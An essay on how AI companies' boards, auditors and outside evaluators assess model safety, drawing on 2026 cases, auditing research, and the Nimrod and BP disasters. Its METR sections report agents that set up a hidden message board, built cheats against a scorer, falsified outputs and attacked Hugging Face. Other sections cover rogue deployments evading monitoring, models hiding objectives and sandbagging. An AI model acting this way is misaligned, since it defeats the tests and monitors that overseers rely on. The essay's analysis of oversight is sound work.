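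Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee risks rarely win, but courts have let some cases proceed where the risk was central to the business. A 2015 listeria outbreak from Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for the bacterium, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed shareholders to sue. A similar claim over the Boeing 737 MAX went ahead in 2021.

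The duty gives boards a reason to build a reporting system and weakens the incentive to avoid finding out about problems. Blue Bell's tests detected listeria, but the results didn't reach the board, so a better reporting system would have helped. An AI company could have an excellent reporting system and still have little useful information to report, because its tests may not detect the danger. Anthropic's directors could have read all of the system card for Mythos 5 without learning how reckless the model was.

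The duty to heed warnings has a similar limit. In a 2019 case about the drug company Clovis Oncology, shareholders alleged that managers had reported a drug's success rate using responses that later scans had not confirmed. The clinical trial's rules counted only confirmed responses, so directors who knew the rules could recognise the warning. AI developers have no agreed rules for what counts as a success in a safety test, so a director who hears that a score is "inconclusive" can't easily tell whether that is a warning or normal for the field.

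Courts have also mostly limited the duty to cases where a company broke the law. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a huge cyberattack, because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. A board that received weak safety evidence, discussed it and approved a release would probably have met its legal duty.

### The White House Accord

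President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Trump called the accord morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements.

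The signatories of an accord on superintelligence agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team check those controls, and to have an independent outsider assess them. Each company also agreed to designate an independent board committee. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the committee must oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

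Having directors hear from the safety team and two sets of auditors is a sensible response to information being lost or concealed, because the directors then depend less on what the chief executive chooses to mention. But both the internal team and the outside auditor have to determine whether controls are "operating as intended". A filter can work as its designers intended and still miss most dangerous requests, just as the GPT-4o tests worked as intended and still missed a problem.

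A committee also can't question a release it hasn't heard about. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with the power to delay releases. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update seven months later. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and it did not mention the committee in its account of the episode.

*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a 10-person board outside the companies to police the safety of AI tools.

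### Auditors inside the company

Banks and listed companies have long used *internal audit*, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might do the same. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not specify who should do the checking.

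A company would have to decide what its auditors examine. They could audit the model itself, for example by checking whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect real behaviour; the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and incident response; or governance, including who can approve a release and who can override an objection. Gomez and colleagues find that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer, but they provide less evidence about the model.

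The company would also have to choose who does the audits. Its own employees pose less of a security risk but may be less independent, while an outside firm has the reverse problem. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive could give auditors different levels of access, from policies and organisation charts up to logs and code. More access improves the audits but increases the risk of a leak.

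Audits are harder to schedule at an AI developer than at a bank. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, with the model checked most often. Continuous auditing would keep up with releases better, but it would take time from the safety staff who run the tests.

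One objection to audits is that auditors would rely on the same weak tests. An auditor who reruns a saturated benchmark gets the same saturated score, and one who confirms that 16 employees answered a survey has not learned whether their answers were right. Gomez and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that filters let some harmful requests through and that new attack methods make old results less reliable. An audit could even do harm if directors mistook a check on the process for a check on the model.

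The objection is strongest against audits of the model, but auditors could have found several failures at OpenAI and Anthropic without better measurement. An auditor who compared OpenAI's rules for model behaviour with its release tests could have noticed that no test covered sycophancy. At Anthropic, auditors could have found the open internet connection, or asked why reviewers kept dismissing correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

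Auditors could restore some of the information lost on the way to the board. They could require every release recommendation to give the probability of problems instead of a verdict, name those who disagreed, and list what nobody had tested. They could then compare the safety team's probabilities with what happened after release. If problems the team had rated at 5% occurred 30% of the time, directors would know to trust its next estimate less. With 20 or 30 forecasts a year about common problems, this record would become useful fairly soon. But the team could forecast catastrophes for decades without giving the auditors anything to check.

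## What outside evaluators saw when they were let in

An AI company may know little about its models' risks because it hasn't looked hard enough, or because nobody yet knows how to measure them. Outside experts with access to the company's internal information can help show which. If they reach firm answers within weeks, the company could have learned much of what it didn't know by trying harder. If they are still unsure after seeing what the staff see, part of the uncertainty comes from the state of the science, and a more diligent company would face it too.

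METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, had several kinds of access to AI companies in 2026.

| Subject and month of publication | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | The best internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information, for an assessment window of one month | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave without notice |
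| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident (August) | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff, over six days on site | Redact |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Redact or veto |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information |

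### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to find out why. They spent six days there in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report.

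*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July an agent set up an unsanctioned message board after deciding it could not solve its task legitimately. Within hours, other agents had used the board to develop a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheats look legitimate. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other over the week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

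The investigators produced this detailed answer in six days. They also identified the models responsible, mainly an unreleased internal one, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5% of the activity. Their account of the agents' motives is less reliable than their account of events because it relies on the agents' written reasoning, which had misled Anthropic about its own incidents. The records were also flawed, since more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The investigators found few signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

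OpenAI had limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents were already using such boards during training in May, and its own systems were still being compromised after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either of these events, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation.

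Evaluators have also found vulnerabilities that nobody had yet reported. METR lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders found them while testing the systems that monitor a company's internal agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another worked with a Redwood employee at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Preparing for an outside evaluation can also help. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR.

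A few skilled people can quickly find out some of what a company doesn't know, especially about a past event or a specific flaw. But after they find several vulnerabilities in three weeks, the company still doesn't know how many are left.

### Agents inside four companies

In its pilot on four companies, METR examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that operates on its own without any person knowing about it or allowing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

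It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. The second half is much firmer than the first, because "plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a company would want to respond differently to each.

One would expect this if capability is easier to assess than propensity, at least while models still fail at the dangerous task. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so even the reassuring part would probably soon be out of date. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a board could not use the report to tell whether its own company was doing worse than the others.

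### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the best test of what deep access can achieve. METR examined whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to cross an early-warning threshold in its safety framework. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about Anthropic's August risk report, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to notice and fix problems before the next model.

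In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The private version of its report, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) puts Anthropic's central estimate there at just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because a factor of 1.97 is about as worrying as one of 2.03, even though only the second crosses the threshold.

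METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be correct, since models should cross such a threshold before they become dangerous.

METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's pace alongside the November review. Most of the team thought that by October the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times the earlier pace would have surprised them. The team based this partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5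 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the explanation. In an informal Slack poll, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because employees who write code much faster can still have to wait for training runs.

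A rough calculation shows how much the verdict depends on these numbers. Suppose the pace has risen by a factor $g$ and AI caused a share $s$ of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen only by a factor of $1+(1-s)(g-1)$, so AI multiplies it by

$$m = \frac{g}{1+(1-s)(g-1)}$$

With $g=2$ and $s=0.8$, $m$ is about 1.7, which is below the threshold. It rises to 2.1, above the threshold, with $g=3$ and falls to 1.2 with $g=1.3$. All three values of $m$ are somewhat too low, because AI was already helping in the earlier period. If the threshold is instead defined as comparing today's pace with the old one regardless of the cause, METR's central estimate is right at the threshold. These figures describe October, so we can't tell from them whether the July models had crossed the threshold, but the same difficulty applies to both dates.

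METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain which was right. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. This is strong evidence that the company's ignorance came from more than a lack of effort, since Anthropic had the data, its researchers knew the work first-hand, and an outside team spent 11 weeks on the question.

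More access might still have narrowed the range. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR had not asked to try those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. But Anthropic's own researchers, who faced none of these limits, were also uncertain.

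Research speed is probably easier to measure than safety quality, because Anthropic has years of benchmark scores to compare but no such record for catastrophes. If experts can't tell from the inside whether research is going 1.3 times or three times as fast, I would not expect them to put a precise figure on the chance of a catastrophe.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that outside readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

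Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that, because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, evaluators should see it privately and publish their reasoned conclusions.

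The argument for redaction is stronger here than for most safety evidence. A company has good reason not to publish what makes AI research faster, whether it worries about a race or wants to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction. In the report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made no unacknowledged redactions that mattered to the conclusions, perhaps because the report dealt with misbehaviour rather than research methods.

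Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated that attack, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) presents this as a personal view, accepts that some redactions are necessary, and gives three reasons: companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, outside scientists have different incentives from employees, and people can judge the evaluators only if the evidence is published. The last reason seems especially important because a company can choose a friendly evaluator, whose bare verdict of "low risk" would look the same as a careful evaluator's.

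Companies can also influence a report without redacting anything. In the four-company pilot, METR let any participant withdraw without disclosure before it approved the release of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company withdrew. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

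METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. It took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for the August and November assessments, but it needs access to do this work and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

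The terms have improved in some respects. The pilot companies had no right to approve the final report, and for the November assessment METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. They changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. They expect different terms in future.

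### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independently assessed" could mean that an evaluator read one document or spent 11 weeks inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | Mainly whether claims about that system hold up, if the information is accurate |
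| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted across systems and processes | The same, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant |

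Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice in January 2026. They recommended it as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

On these descriptions, the October review probably falls short of AAL-1, since the reviewers saw only a report. The OpenAI investigation fits AAL-1 best. The pilot also looked at how companies use and monitor AI internally, which partly meets AAL-2. The November assessment's access came closest to AAL-2, but it covered only one kind of risk, and Anthropic could refuse requests. None of the four could rule out that a company had withheld something important.

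The levels mainly describe protection against concealment. Even if an auditor at AAL-4 established that a company was hiding nothing, the company might still not know how safe its model was. Brundage and colleagues do ask auditors to protect the construct validity of tests, but auditors can't run a valid test that nobody has invented, however much access they have. Cotra similarly argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove, and would rather have outsiders produce new evidence than check existing claims.

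### Audits with a planted flaw

In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer, so a clean result could mean that the model is sound or that the auditors missed something. Researchers can test how good auditors are by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to seek high scores from the automated systems that grade AI answers, including by exploiting their supposed biases. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because its training documents said that graders liked chocolate. It also learned not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

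This is encouraging for deep access, but three out of four is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 19% to 99%. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, so a team could find an explanation by searching for the right words. A flaw that arises by accident may have no such documents describing it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and found that models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

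People cannot audit every model this thoroughly, so Anthropic researchers built AI agents to do it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single agent found the chocolate-adding model's objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

A known detection rate tells a company how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and auditors find such a flaw with probability $d$ and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is flawed is

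$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9}$$

At a detection rate of 13%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% only to 8.8%. The chance falls to 6.1% at a detection rate of 42% and to 2.7% at 75%. Newer agents are probably better auditors, but newer models may also hide flaws better, so a company would need to keep measuring the detection rate.

Auditors have done worse when the hidden property was a capability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which a separate team had trained to deliberately underperform. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones, even though they could examine the models' internal activity. Further training on correct answers was the most promising way to bring out hidden abilities, but it could also make a model that had not been trained to underperform look as if it had.

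## Compliance documents and actual safety

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model, found it unusually willing to deceive, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version after largely fixing what it believed was the cause. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was more than 200 pages long. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic released the model without one.

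The Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 cards are both *compliance artifacts*, meaning documents, processes or certificates that show someone did safety work, whatever its effect on the model. *Substance* is work that changes a model's safety quality or the company's knowledge of it. The same item can be both. The Opus 4 card shows that Anthropic arranged outside testing and records a search that changed the product. Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 did not change the model, but Anthropic learned from it that those tests no longer worked well.

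The length of a safety document is a poor guide to how much testing a company did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Outsiders could check much less in it than in Anthropic's 120-page document, which is a good reason to criticise it. But a short card doesn't prove that Google tested little, and the company published a longer technical report that June.

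### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists usually call a gap between what an organisation professes and what it does or achieves *decoupling*. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them. A firm with the expected departments and policies gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. Following every policy strictly could interfere with that work, so the firm lets its daily activity diverge from its policies, which is called *policy–practice decoupling*. An example would be an AI company that promised to test every model before release and then skipped a test to meet a deadline.

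*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that this account is too narrow. Growing demands for transparency and accountability push organisations to do what their policies require. But an organisation can follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose, which the paper calls *means–ends decoupling*. An AI company would be an example if it ran every test it had promised but the tests could not detect the danger.

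Means–ends decoupling is more likely when a firm cannot observe the quality of its own safety work. A hospital that adopts a useless hygiene routine can see that infections have not fallen and try something else. An AI developer has no comparable measure for catastrophic harm, so it could keep using a useless test for years. Means–ends decoupling is also harder to detect than a skipped test, which leaves a gap in the records and probably an employee who knows about it. If a company runs a test that does not work, the records are complete and everyone involved may sincerely believe in the test.

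A company's practice can depart from its stated policy, which researchers call decoupling, without anyone intending it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers worked out their own response without firm-wide coordination, some decoupled deliberately and others drifted into it. Deliberate decoupling was associated with managers knowing more than outsiders. An AI company that can't assess its own model has less knowledge to hide from outsiders, but its practice can still drift from its policy.

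Forcing companies to follow their policies to the letter may not improve safety. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) comments on an argument that sustainability standards involve a trade-off between compliance and achievement. Strict, uniform rules make it easy to check who complies, but they leave less room to adapt when a rule doesn't suit the situation. A law that fixed a list of AI tests would have this problem, since models can outgrow a test within months, but letting companies choose their own tests would make it harder to spot a company that was avoiding the difficult ones.

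*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to study how companies' social-responsibility activities affect the environment and society, not just whether companies carry them out. This is good advice where someone can measure the effect, for instance by sampling a river for pollution, but nobody has a comparable measurement for rare AI harms.

### Checks that can only reassure

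In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits spread through British public life, from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors could seldom judge the work itself, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Power called these audits "rituals of verification". They reassured people, and when one failed, people tended to demand more auditing, partly because it was hard to tell what audits achieved.

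Under the White House Accord, assessors judge whether a company's controls work as intended, which encourages this kind of audit. But Power was interpreting a broad trend and did not estimate what share of audits are useless. Even an auditor who checks only the control systems can find a control that someone has switched off.

Courts can come to rely on the same records. Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Employers had introduced grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, partly to show that they complied with civil rights law. Judges increasingly treated the existence of these procedures and policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without examining whether they worked. Judges were most likely to defer when they ruled on something they could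 not observe directly.

A judge deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care would be in a similar position to a judge in an employment case, with a long system card to consider. The comparison is imperfect because the plaintiff in an AI case could call technical experts to challenge the tests, but those experts would still struggle to say how safe the model was.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term *probative blindness* for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. These activities do harm when people mistake a weak review for a strong one. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a review passes every safe model and 98% of the unsafe ones. A pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 9.8%. Executives who believe that the review stops 80% of unsafe models will put the chance at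 2.2%. If they add safeguards whenever they think the risk is above 5%, they will leave them out of a model that passes. Without the review, they would have put the risk at 10% and added the safeguards, so the company would have been safer.

Organisations may keep such a review because it serves other purposes. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) argues that organisations' safety work is primarily a performance, which may help to prevent injuries but does not exist only for that purpose.

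### The Nimrod safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how safety cases, which are used in safety-critical industries, could apply to advanced AI. Anthropic's eight-claim argument about catastrophic risk has a similar form.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Four years later, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

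Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a hot duct had ignited fuel, which had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling (executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE had listed the fire hazard from that duct but had not properly assessed it. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including this one. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

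This was mostly policy–practice decoupling. The rules called for people to assess each hazard and for an independent adviser to check their work, but neither happened properly. BAE also deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave judged that competent work would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The ignorance was therefore avoidable, which is not always true of ignorance about an AI model.

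Those involved widely and sincerely believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this also played a part. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 years without a given kind of accident still leaves about a one-in-seven chance of one in the next five years. Engineers fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so there were about 16 years of relevant experience by 2005, which raises the chance to almost one in four. The formula is pessimistic, but even a tenth of that risk would have been reason enough to read the reports.

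In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that military safety cases were generally long and obscure, sometimes to give them a "thud factor", and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He said their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and that auditors paid more attention to how a safety case was produced than to its content. Witnesses at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar complaints.

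He called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and he recommended replacing them with short "Risk Cases" rather than abolishing them. The armed forces and their regulator would write these themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. AI developers usually avoid the outsourcing problem by writing their own system cards, but they have the same incentive to argue that the product is safe, and their cards have been getting longer.

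### Falling injury rates at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company. On the board's recommendation, BP set up and funded an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined safety management at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

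The panel distinguished *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as falls, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had measured process safety mainly by injury rates. Those rates had improved significantly, and the panel thought BP's system for managing personal safety was relatively effective. But BP took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

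A refinery's injury rate doesn't show how likely a major explosion is, because explosions are too rare to affect it in most years. If the chance of an explosion rose from 1% to 4% a year, the refinery would still have no explosion in 96 years out of 100, and its injury rate would look normal in those years. If the company also prevented a few falls by fitting better handrails, the injury rate would improve while the refinery became more dangerous.

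BP's audits focused on whether the management systems required by law were in place, and the panel saw no sign that BP used the audits to check whether those systems delivered the desired safety. Auditors repeatedly reported some of the same problems, and equipment inspections were overdue. BP also combined figures as they moved up the organisation, so reports to the head of the refining and marketing business did not show each refinery separately.

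Texas City is a closer parallel to AI than the Nimrod, because BP sincerely pursued a real improvement in injury rates, which were the wrong measure. Refusal rates and everyday misbehaviour are similarly easy for companies to count, and may reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster. BP had an advantage over AI developers because it also tracked some data relevant to process safety, although it apparently did not understand or accept what the data indicated. Chemical engineers know which leaks and overdue inspections tend to come before an explosion, but nobody has an equally good list of warning signs for an AI catastrophe.

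Both inquiries began after people had died, so they can't show how often poor paperwork leads to disaster. The panel noted that other companies also relied on injury rates, and most of their refineries did not explode. The accounting controls that US companies report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act provide a much larger sample.

### A working test

Companies cannot measure how much each activity reduces rare harms, so they cannot directly separate the activities that improve safety from those that only produce paperwork. A more practical test is whether an activity's result could have stopped or changed a release, and whether one ever has. Here is how some activities at Anthropic and OpenAI do on this test.

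| Activity | Could it have changed the release? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests of an early Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes, Anthropic released a later version with fixes |
| Assessment of whether Opus 4 could help with weapons | Yes | Yes, Anthropic added stricter protections |
| Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 | Perhaps, if the model had misbehaved badly despite recognising the tests | No |
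| Experts' informal checks of the flattering GPT-4o update | Yes, but OpenAI gave more weight to user trials | No |
| A sycophancy test for the same update | No, because OpenAI had no such test for releases | No |

A safety framework ties certain test results to certain actions in advance, partly to ensure that tests can change a release. Exceptions determine how firm that tie is. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The exception may be sensible in a race, but with it, even clear evidence of danger from a test might not change the release.

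Before each evaluation, companies could write down which result would change the release. If nobody can name one, the evaluation may still be useful research, but a clean result should not count as evidence that the model is safe to release.

A review that has never changed a release may still be useful, since the models may all have been acceptable. Suppose one release in ten needs a change and the review catches half of these. It would then change 5% of releases, and after 20 releases there would be a 36% chance that it had never changed one. That chance would fall below 5% only after 59 releases, or about 18 years at one major release every 110 days. The firm could test the review much sooner by planting a flaw and seeing whether the review catches it.

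The test also needs to define "changing a release" broadly. Much of the best safety work happens during training, long before anyone proposes a release date. Monitoring is also useful if it can lead a company to withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A company could also cheat the test by announcing a short delay for show, so reviewers should ask what the activity found and what the company did about it.

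### Whether paperwork can become substance

One objection to the test is that it undervalues documents that have no effect at first. Writing a system card forces staff to assemble evidence, notice gaps and explain their reasoning, and these skills may matter later. Lars Thøger Christensen and colleagues (2013) argued that companies' talk about social responsibility, which they called "aspirational talk", can lead to real change even when their practice falls short of it. Employees and critics can hold a company to a promise it has made publicly.

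Anthropic's experience provides some support for this view. It wrote its 2025 sabotage report for practice, and by 2026 it was publishing risk reports detailed enough for METR to criticise particular judgements. Assembling transcripts for METR also led it to discover a break-in that its own search had missed.

The objection is right that a company should not drop every document that fails the test today. But people improve mainly at tasks where they can see how well they did. BP got better at preventing injuries because injuries were frequent enough to show what worked. A team that writes system cards gets quick feedback from readers on whether a card is clear and complete, but almost none on whether the team's own judgement about catastrophic risk was correct. Practice will make the team better at writing cards and probably at managing common harms, but may do little to help with rare ones.

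It also matters who learns from writing a safety case. BAE's staff may have learned something from writing the one for the Nimrod, but the engineers who worked on the aircraft every day at RAF Kinloss learned nothing from it. They had no part in writing it, and very few people there knew that it existed.

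## What Sarbanes-Oxley showed about paper compliance

Since 2004, most sizeable US companies have had to state every year whether the controls over their accounts work. Hundreds later corrected those accounts, so researchers can compare what the companies certified with what came to light afterwards, and see how often a formal report on a risk fails to identify it.

### What the Act requires

Enron, an energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its books, and went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits by billions of dollars, and went bankrupt the following July. The same firm, Arthur Andersen, had audited both. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that month. Three of its provisions concern a company's knowledge of its own accounts:

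- *Section 302*: the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that the company's filings contain no material misstatements, that they have evaluated its controls, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weakness.
- *Section 404(a)*: management states in each annual report whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the year.
- *Section 404(b)*: an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares are exempt, as are many newer ones.

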